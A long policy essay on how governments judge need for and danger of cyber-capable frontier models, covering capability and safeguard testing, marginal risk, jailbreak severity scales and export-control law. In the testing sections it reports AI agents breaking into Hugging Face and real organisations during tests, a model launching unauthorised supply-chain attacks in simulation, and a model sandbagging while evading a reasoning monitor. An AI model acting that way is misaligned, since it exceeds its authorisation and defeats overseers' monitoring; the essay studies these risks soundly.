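It is hard to say whose need was greater. Axios could not establish how the National Security Agency was using Mythos, though other organisations were mostly scanning their own systems for weaknesses. If the NSA was doing the same, its claim was also about defence, but of government networks. The agency also spies on foreign networks, so it may have been using the model differently. Neither side had an equally good substitute in late April, but on May 7 OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders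 of critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who said it was roughly on par with Mythos. Mythos did narrowly better on one major test.

Waiting harmed the excluded organisations and the people who rely on their software. The government risked slower service if the expansion went ahead and there was too little computing capacity. Anthropic could have prevented that by reserving a share of its capacity for agencies, or by admitting new partners in batches as more computers came online. The capacity objection therefore justified guaranteeing the government's service, but only the fear of misuse could justify keeping everyone else out.

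On the day the dispute became public, Axios reported that White House officials were drafting guidance to let agencies adopt Mythos despite the Pentagon's designation. This plan to increase the government's own use of the model makes the worry about capacity more believable, but also more self-interested.

Anthropic and the US government kept talking. Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on May 7 and 8 about defending against attacks by models like Mythos Preview, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). On June 2 the company announced a larger expansion than the one officials had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, the company would admit about 150 new organisations from more than 15 countries.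 Many supply power, water, healthcare or communications, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reports that the new organisations include government bodies.

Organisations on the original list that were included in this group had waited almost five weeks since the objection became public. Anthropic's announcement covers the security requirements but does not mention computing capacity, so it is unclear whether the company had found more capacity or officials had stopped worrying about it.

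The agreement was also less complete than the announcement implied. The administration had approved 111 organisations and Anthropic later added about 50, for a total close to the 150 newcomers. If these are the same organisations, officials had not approved about a third of the expansion beforehand.

### A government that judges its own need

Trump turned the government's claim that it needs frontier models into official policy on June 5. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the military, the intelligence agencies and other parts of the government with a national security role to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". It gave agencies 120 days to change how they buy AI so that they could quickly adopt models from several vendors and close the gap between what the public and national security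 staff can use.

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade, or materially change an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) links the memorandum to the executive order of June 2, which asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine a powerful new model before other trusted partners receive it. Together, the two documents would give the government early access to such models and have it adopt them quickly.

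*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz, makes the best case for NSPM-11's policy of buying from several vendors. It describes the United States as one of the largest customers of a technology that it did not design, cannot replicate and cannot easily give up. Having several vendors gives the government a substitute if one of them fails or refuses to cooperate. But the better this works, the less essential any single model is to the government. NSPM-11 therefore supports a strong claim to frontier AI in general and a weaker claim to Mythos in particular.

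One objection is that a government that is also a customer judges its own need. Under NSPM-11, for example, the head of an agency may keep for up to a year a vendor that the memorandum would otherwise exclude, if the relationship is "necessary" for national security. The agency that wants the product decides whether it is necessary. It must report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days, but nobody outside the executive branch has to agree.

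Officials can reply that they know about secret operations that no outsider could assess, and that somebody has to decide quickly. This is a good answer when an agency is only buying something, because its limited budget gives it a reason not to exaggerate its need. In April the White House asked other organisations to go without access, which cost the government nothing. Offering to pay for reserved capacity would have been better evidence of need than objecting to other users.

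Agencies' actions can also reveal more than their statements. The NSA used Mythos Preview while the Defense Department, which it belongs to, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. One of Axios's sources said that other parts of the department were using it too. An agency that keeps using a tool its own department is trying to remove probably finds it hard to replace.

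The episode also shows that the government is made up of separate customers. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Axios that when one agency's failed contract negotiation becomes policy for everyone, other agencies look for exceptions. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing alongside Nguyen, wonders how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's talent and technology. Nguyen thinks Congress should set the legal limits on AI in national security, and Horowitz thinks it should watch how agencies use the technology.

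Meeting the government's need can also harm people. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy organisation EPIC, argues that NSPM-11 only pays lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The four questions do not cover such harm, because they test how much an agency needs a model, not whether the agency's intended use should be allowed.

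### Developers that call every release essential

OpenAI accepted the White House's request to restrict GPT-5.6 in June, but complained that this kind of process keeps its best tools from "users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners who need them" (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). That list covers almost everyone who might want the model, and OpenAI could say the same about every release, since a developer's newest model is usually its best. The claim may be true, but officials can't use it to tell an urgent release from an ordinary one.

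The question about substitutes makes the claim more specific. OpenAI's customers still had GPT-5.5, and vetted cyber defenders had a version with fewer safeguards. They lacked only GPT-5.6's improvements, so OpenAI would need to identify people who could not do something important without them. Cyber defenders might be among those people, but most users lose little by using the previous model for a few more weeks.

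OpenAI's better argument is against repeating the restriction. The company called it a short-term step towards broader availability within weeks, and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. If the government delayed every model by a few weeks, the public would always be a few weeks behind, and the harm would add up even if no single delay mattered much.

Anthropic's claims of need deserve somewhat more trust because the company had kept Mythos Preview from the public for two months. On June 2 it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber capabilities. But a week later it changed its position and released Fable 5. It may only have been waiting for the results of its safeguard tests. However, it had filed for its stock market listing on June 1, and outsiders could not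 tell how much the listing influenced the launch date.

### When the danger is also the best defence

Finding software flaws is a harder case because attackers and defenders both want the ability. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Reuters notes that some industry experts consider the fears of unchecked hacking overstated. If Anthropic is right, a total ban would waste the time defenders have before such models spread, while an unrestricted release would give attackers the tool immediately.

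Cyber defenders therefore rely mostly on partial access, through programmes such as Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. Its roughly 200 partners are at most about one in a thousand of them.

More access does not always make software safer, because somebody has to repair the flaws the model finds. By May 22 Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic points out that many patches were still on the way and that it had probably missed some that were already done. But two weeks later the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 1,596 flaws disclosed through Anthropic's initiative and 97 fixed. While maintainers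 have this backlog, another week without the model does them little harm, and more people scanning their code would lengthen it.

Companies that own their code, by contrast, can fix the flaws they find, as Mozilla could. Businesses using Anthropic's Claude Security product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, so companies could already find and fix many flaws without a Mythos-class model. Anthropic says public models still miss the most sophisticated flaws. Mythos-class access is therefore most valuable to organisations that have already dealt with the easier flaws and have the engineers to fix the rest.

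Other organisations can benefit without using the model. David Solomon, chief executive of Goldman Sachs, which was testing Mythos, said in June that companies should share information about these models more widely so that others can learn from it. A small water company may have nobody who could use Mythos to search for flaws. It needs its software supplier to find them and send patches, and somebody to install the patches promptly.

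## How danger is shown

A government that wants to restrict a model has to judge how dangerous it is. Officials can test what the model can do with its safeguards switched off, test how well the safeguards work, or estimate the *marginal risk*, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people can already cause with other tools.

Whether a model is judged dangerous can depend on whether officials look at its capability, its safeguards or its marginal risk. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so an official who looked only at capability would have kept it from the public. The evidence on its safeguards was mixed. Thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, but Amazon's researchers got past some of the protections within days. The marginal risk depended on what Amazon's technique gave an attacker that other models did not, which was nothing according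 to Anthropic's later tests.

The right measurement also depends on the threat. Safeguards that screen users' requests don't help once a thief has copied the model, and they help little if the model attacks a system that no user asked it to attack, so capability matters most in those cases. When the public uses a model over the internet, the safeguards and the alternatives available to users matter too.

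### Testing what a model can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most detailed tests of hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking complete control of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

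Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 10% to 60%. The exact rate may matter little to an attacker who can keep trying, but on a real network a failed attempt might alert somebody. AISI's simulation had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got inside, and could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

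OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the simulation, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI also has 95 shorter tasks that each test one skill. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That gap is too small to mean much. In April, AISI reported a 73% pass rate for Mythos Preview on expert tasks, though perhaps on a different selection.

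Mythos reportedly did better in later runs. The website Tech Jacks Solutions says Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 runs on the company network and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, but it could not check the figures against AISI's own publication.

These results cast some doubt on one defence of the June suspension. An administration official said the government had left other models alone because none of them reached Mythos's level, but GPT-5.5 was already on sale and came close to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. The official may have meant Mythos 5, a later and possibly stronger model.

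AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision. If so, developers cannot easily leave it out, and overseers have to test every frontier model, including those not intended for security work.

The tests also go out of date. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's researchers said the newest models were starting to exceed the limits of the tests. If a government set its threshold at a pass mark on such a test, every new model would soon cross it.

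### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra

OpenAI rates its own models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI put at this level.

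OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because Astra could have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one. OpenAI therefore made a new version of the test with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

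OpenAI's experts also had Astra try to break into a web browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and well protected. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

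Irregular, an outside company, was more cautious about the best-protected systems. It tests models on real software and hardware, grouped by expected difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's results may differ because it allowed up to 41 hours and as many as 64 helper agents, or because the two companies mean different things by "hardened".

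OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI describes only two. It is withholding their names while the flaws may remain unpatched, so outsiders cannot yet check the result. The rating is an inference from a few impressive attacks. It is still reasonable, because a test can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Astra might have done more with more time or better prompting.

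A model could also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. OpenAI had to instruct Astra to behave this way, so the experiment does not show that Astra hid anything in its real tests, but it does make a low score from a future model less reassuring.

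OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after announcing the rating. It had decided that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. A rule based on capability alone would have kept Astra off the market on the same evidence.

### When the model acts on its own

AISI's September results on Astra concern a different danger. In a simulation, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or services they rely on. AISI found that it did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

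OpenAI's own test had suggested the opposite. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a simulation to see whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure when they could not solve a task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in the simulation GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Astra may have learned to behave well in situations resembling the July incident without becoming more restrained elsewhere. On September 9, before AISI published its results, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

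Testing can itself cause harm. To find out what models can do, AISI gives them open internet access and disables some of their safety filters. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that some agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An overseer that demands more thorough capability tests must also make sure they stay contained.

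### Testing the safeguards

Tests of safeguards usually measure how often a model refuses forbidden requests. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The requests are attempts to trick the model, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. The comparison between models is also not entirely fair. OpenAI acknowledges that it made its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so earlier models do worse.

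A 91.5% refusal rate offers less protection if an attacker can try repeatedly. Ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and developers ban suspicious accounts. OpenAI therefore also runs a harder test, which the model passes only if it resists every attack in a series. In normal use, classifiers also check the requests and answers.

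OpenAI also looks for new jailbreaks. It ran an automated search, one part of which used the equivalent of at least 200,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, and found more ways to get help with exploits. The company says it took measures against them. Four private firms, which had more information about the safeguards than an ordinary attacker would, then looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. This is good evidence that such a jailbreak is hard to find, but Anthropic had similar evidence before it released Fable 5.

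An overseer also needs to know which version of a product somebody tested. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives vetted security workers a version of Astra that uses the same model as the standard version but has fewer restrictions. When asked to write code proving that a flaw is exploitable, the standard version completed 2.4% of the tasks and the Daybreak Blue version 92%. If officials assessed only the Daybreak Blue version, they would badly overstate the capabilities available to the public. If they assessed only the standard version, they would learn little about the harm someone could do with a stolen Daybreak Blue account.

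### Marginal risk as a calculation

Marginal risk depends on both the model and the alternatives. For a given number of attempts at misuse, it is roughly a product:

*share of attempts that get past the safeguards × ability gained beyond other available tools × harm that ability enables*

Suppose people make 10,000 attempts to misuse a model, and its safeguards block 99% of them, so 100 get through. If those 100 attempts produce nothing that a public model would not have provided, the marginal risk is zero, however alarming the jailbreak looks. The invented figures below compare this model with another that has better safeguards but offers attackers something new.

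| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at misuse | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share blocked | 99% | 99.9% |
| Attempts that get through | 100 | 10 |
| Share of those that gain a new ability | 0% | 20% |
| Attacks made possible | 0 | 2 |
| Average damage per attack | $5 million | $5 million |
| Added harm | $0 | $10 million |

Model B lets through a tenth as many attempts as Model A, but its release does more damage. An overseer who compared only blocking rates would restrict Model A, the less harmful of the two.

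Some inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Developers can measure the share of attempts they block in a test, and they can run other models on the same tasks to estimate what an attacker gains. But they have to guess how hard real attackers will try and, for the most part, how much damage attacks that have not happened would do. The share of attempts blocked can also fall suddenly. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the 1% success rate for Model A could rise to nearly 100% for everyone who uses the jailbreak.

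A claim that a model gives attackers "nothing new" also has to account for speed and price. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text. An attacker who could already find a certain kind of flaw benefits if he can now find three for the same money.

Officials also have to decide which alternatives count. A rival's commercial model has its own safeguards, and its developer can withdraw it. Neither is true of an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested for hacking, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, trailed the frontier by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The marginal risk of a closed model's hacking skills should therefore shrink a good deal within a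 year, even if its safeguards stay the same. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

### An idea from the debate on open models

The term became prominent in the debate over whether developers should publish their models' weights, the numbers that let others run a model. Critics of open models pointed out, for example, that a language model could give accurate information about dangerous viruses. Defenders replied that the same information was on the internet. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a policy brief summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), recommended comparing open models with closed models or with older technology.

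*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this advice into a six-step method. An analyst first specifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete, though they added that this did not make the studies wrong.

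Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk separately for each threat. They found that open image models clearly added risk because the models made it easy to produce sexual images of real people without consent. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk to be low and knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded in using open models this way. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, Mythos Preview put the assumption about that balance in doubt, and Glasswing was an attempt to preserve defenders' better access.

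Kapoor and colleagues also warned against using the method alone to decide whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits of releasing the model and the downsides of withholding it, and it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. Unforeseen dangers are a more serious problem for open models, which nobody can recall once people have copied them. A company that runs its own model can switch it off if officials underestimated the risk, though that does not help anyone already attacked.

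### The rising baseline

The main objection to marginal risk is that every release raises the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose five developers release models in turn, and each gives attackers 10% more ability than they had before. Each release looks reasonable because it adds little, but together the five increase attackers' ability by 61%.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve companies' safety policies and found that several already measure risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to weaken across the industry. Under such a policy, a company that wants to release a dangerous model benefits when a rival releases one first.

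One possible reply is to measure every model against the tools available on a fixed date, such as January 1, 2026, so that small increases add up in the official figures. But the comparison would become less realistic every month. By 2028 it might classify a model as highly dangerous even though anyone could download a better one for free. Limiting that model would hurt its legitimate users without stopping an attacker.

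Officials can avoid this by using the two baselines for different decisions. A comparison with current tools better shows whether restricting one model would prevent harm now. A comparison with a fixed date shows how far the total danger has risen, which matters for spending on defence and for industry-wide rules. It would also show when a series of individually harmless approvals had together raised the danger to a level officials would not have chosen.

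### Rating jailbreaks

The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters because a serious attack usually involves many steps, and a narrow jailbreak may help with only one of them. Anthropic calls a jailbreak "minor" if it gets no further than the classifiers' safety margin, and it puts the Amazon technique in this group.

After the June suspension, Anthropic and its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, drafted a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that they modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The levels run from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

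A jailbreak gets points for four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks and targets it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise if they think the formula understates the danger, for instance because the jailbreak has no quick fix. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer, scoring stops at CJS-0.

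That rule makes marginal risk central to the scale. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell. SecurityBrief UK notes that a technique can also count as severe if it substantially reduces the skill, time or money an attacker needs.

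The Amazon technique would presumably be a CJS-0, since Anthropic's own tests showed that even a small, cheap model could reproduce its one exploit. This reveals a weakness in the draft. A researcher might demonstrate a very broad jailbreak on easy tasks, and the scoring would stop before anyone considered its breadth. Reviewers should have to try the technique on tasks that only the strongest models can do before recording a zero. The draft also came from a company that had just lost two products over a jailbreak it considered minor, so it is worth having people outside the industry test the scoring on real cases.

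Other scales give different results. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 40% of the score on how many developers and models a technique works against, and the rest on the technique's flexibility and the danger of the answers. It does not separately count what an attacker could already do. A jailbreak that gets the same dangerous help from every leading model therefore scores higher on 0DIN's scale, but may score lower on Anthropic's because the help is available elsewhere. 0DIN's score is useful for deciding which techniques the industry should fix first, while Anthropic's is better suited to deciding whether one model should stay on sale.

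OpenAI's testers also test whether jailbreaking a model makes it less capable. A jailbreak that gets a model to cooperate but makes its work much worse is of little use to an attacker. OpenAI says it is also working with others on a common rating system.

A severity scale is useful only if people report jailbreaks. Anthropic now lets anyone submit cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5 without a confidentiality agreement, though it does not pay for them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the programme's openness but points out that it does not cover chemical or biological dangers, and that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. Governments would also have to say what they will do at each level of the scale. Anthropic has promised to start work on the most severe jailbreaks immediately, but companies do not yet know whether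 a CJS-3 jailbreak would lead to a phone call from the government or an export order.

### The case for and against secret benchmarks

The US government has chosen to keep its main test, the NSA's benchmark for covered frontier models, secret.

Keeping the test questions secret makes the results harder to distort. Astra may have seen material from ExploitBench before it was tested, which could have affected its score. A developer that knew the questions could also train a model to fail them. A public list of tasks might give attackers ideas. It could also reveal which weaknesses the government worries about most in its own systems, or what the NSA knows how to do.

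The burden falls first on developers. Ropes & Gray points out that a company may not know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold, and that people outside government cannot comment on the criteria as they could on an ordinary federal standard. A developer can ask for a ruling, but only after paying to build the model. Foreign companies may also hesitate to hand their models to an American intelligence agency.

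Mistakes are also harder to find. While using the public benchmark SEC-bench Pro, OpenAI found that the automatic grader could not reliably determine whether a model had found the right flaw. OpenAI improved the grading and told the benchmark's maintainer. A similar fault in the NSA's test might mislead officials for years. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the problem is worse because the NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to check its work.

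Liu wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They have secure buildings and experienced staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would add time and expense, which Liu considers manageable. The centres would be less independent of the government than of the companies, since they work under Defense Department contracts and the NSA is part of that department. They could catch technical errors, but might be slower to object if officials set the threshold to suit a policy.

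A government could keep much of the benefit of secrecy, and avoid much of the harm, by hiding only the test tasks. AISI has published the length of its simulated attack, the number of attempts, the results and the test's main weaknesses. The NSA could similarly describe the kinds of ability it measures, how many attempts a model gets and roughly what level of success counts as dangerous, while keeping the problems classified. Developers would then have a fair idea, before they finished a model, of whether it would count as dangerous, and outside experts could debate whether the threshold was right.

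## Where the power to restrict comes from

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) points out. The Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The act lets the president control exports of goods, software and technology. The European Union and China have more direct powers.

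### Export licences and "is informed" letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes a list of controlled products, so an exporter can look up in advance whether a sale needs a licence, but an "is informed" letter gives the company no such warning. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has often followed its letters about sales to particular customers in China with public restrictions.

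The June letter was far broader, since it named no suspect customers and applied to every foreign national. It covered those inside the United States through the deemed export rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, the destination of a deemed export is the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

### The two provisions in the June letter

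Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited two provisions. One is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) export regulation *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, which is meant to keep American products from foreign military spies. It covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few countries under stricter controls, such as Iran and North Korea. It names organisations such as Russia's GRU and the intelligence bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. BIS can require a licence for "specific exports" if it sees an unacceptable risk that a product will reach such an organisation or support its military equipment.

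GRU hackers would presumably want a model that finds software flaws, and they could open an account under a false name. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give the finding of risk some basis in the public record, but knows of no precedent for using such a finding to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. To justify so broad a requirement, the government would have to argue that nobody can reliably tell a French hospital from a GRU front. That argument is reasonable for Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for, but much weaker for Mythos 5, because Anthropic knew who its customers were.

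Applying for licences would not have helped Anthropic much. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, so even an application for the hospital would probably have been refused.

Lutnick also cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which concerns "emerging and foundational technologies". The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the president to lead a process in which several agencies identify technologies essential to national security. The agencies must consider what foreign countries are developing, whether controls would work and whether they would hold back American developers. The public must also have a chance to comment. The Commerce Secretary can then control the "technology identified", and can use interim measures such as a letter to one company.

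Lutnick's power to send the letter therefore seems to depend on someone having identified the technology first. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the four members of Congress who wanted to see the department's evidence also asked whether it had followed the process and, if not, why it thought it didn't have to.

Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered them at the House hearing in July. He said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global. His reason was that "is informed" letters do not require approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. But identifying a technology under section 4817 is a separate procedure from reviewing licence applications. Even if Kessler is right about the reviews, he did not say when anyone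 had identified frontier models under that section.

The government could reply that BIS included AI among the fields it listed in 2018, when it asked the public how to identify emerging technologies. The law also gives officials a lot of discretion because, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* notes, it does not define "emerging" or "foundational". But a request for comments on a whole field is not a finding that a particular technology is essential to national security.

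The secretary also may not use section 4817 to control anything described in section 1702(b), a part of US sanctions law that protects "informational materials" such as books and films. Export controls generally lack this protection, and Harvard Law Review treats it as a limit only on sanctions, but section 4817 is an exception. If a model's answers count as informational materials, section 4817, one of Lutnick's two provisions, may not cover them.

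### The government's argument

The administration has not published its legal reasoning. The letter implies an argument with three premises:

1. A frontier model is technology that export law can control.
2. Giving somebody access to the model releases that technology.
3. Releasing it to a foreign national is an export, wherever that person is.

The government needs all three to stop a foreigner from using Fable 5 over the internet.

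#### Is a model controlled technology?

Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other product. Drawings for a missile part, for example, are technology because a manufacturer needs them to make the part. Mayer Brown objects that Lutnick never said which product people need Mythos 5 to make or use. The definition also mentions "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and cannot have been about AI.

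A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the export control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, arguing in part that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". As a result, officials had no listed category for Anthropic's models a year later.

The best reply is that a product does not have to be on the list. Section 744.22 lets BIS send a letter about "any item subject to" the export regulations, which have long covered software and other intangible things. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest case because they are the actual technology, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

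The deemed-export rule might not cover even the weights. It applies to *source code*, which programmers write and read, but not to *object code*, the version a computer runs. Weights are long lists of numbers that people cannot read, so a court might see them as closer to object code. In that case, Anthropic could show them to a foreign employee in California without exporting anything. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review, however, both think that access to weights is probably a release of technology under the rule.

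The government therefore has a good argument about the weights. But Anthropic's customers never receive them.

#### Does access release the model?

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology or source code is released when a foreigner inspects something in a way that reveals it, or receives it in a spoken or written exchange. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but learns nothing about the model's weights or code.

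BIS's past statements complicate the government's position. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June. When it revised its definitions in 2016, it said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as a release.

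The government could reply that enough access to a model amounts to handing over the technology if it lets a competitor reproduce much of the model's skill. Through distillation, a rival laboratory can ask Fable 5 a huge number of questions and use the answers to train its own model to have some of the same abilities. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, did this to its earlier models.

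Harvard Law Review responds by comparing chatbot answers to the object code of ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from its object code with a lot of effort, but BIS does not treat giving a foreigner object code in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chatbot answer a controlled release when the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code one.

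Distillation also requires a huge number of requests, and most people make only a few. Preventing it would be a good reason to limit heavy use or block accounts linked to foreign laboratories, but it does not explain why a Canadian should need a licence to have Fable 5 check a contract.

Rozenshtein suggests that the order could also be defended on the ground that some of the model's *answers* may be controlled technology. If Mythos 5 writes a working attack on software and sends it to someone abroad, that person clearly receives something, and export law already covers some tools for cyberattacks. This argument avoids the problem that the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) likewise notes that remote access to controlled technology can already count as an export.

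But this theory covers only dangerous answers. To ban every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, a point the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models themselves and did not mention answers. The Harvard Law Review adds that an answer nobody has asked for yet is at most potential access.

#### Is release to a foreign national an export?

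This premise has the best support, at least for releases inside the United States. The deemed export rule plainly covers releasing technology to a foreigner there, and the Harvard Law Review argues that Congress has accepted BIS's power to make such a rule. For people abroad, BIS needs to show that something controlled left the country. The weights stayed on the servers, so the government would again have to argue that the model's answers were the controlled export.

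Another problem is that section 744.22 covers only a short list of countries. A deemed export to a French engineer counts as an export to France, which is not on the list. The government could argue that the engineer might pass the technology on, but that risk exists with any product sold to any foreigner, and BIS does not normally control all such sales.

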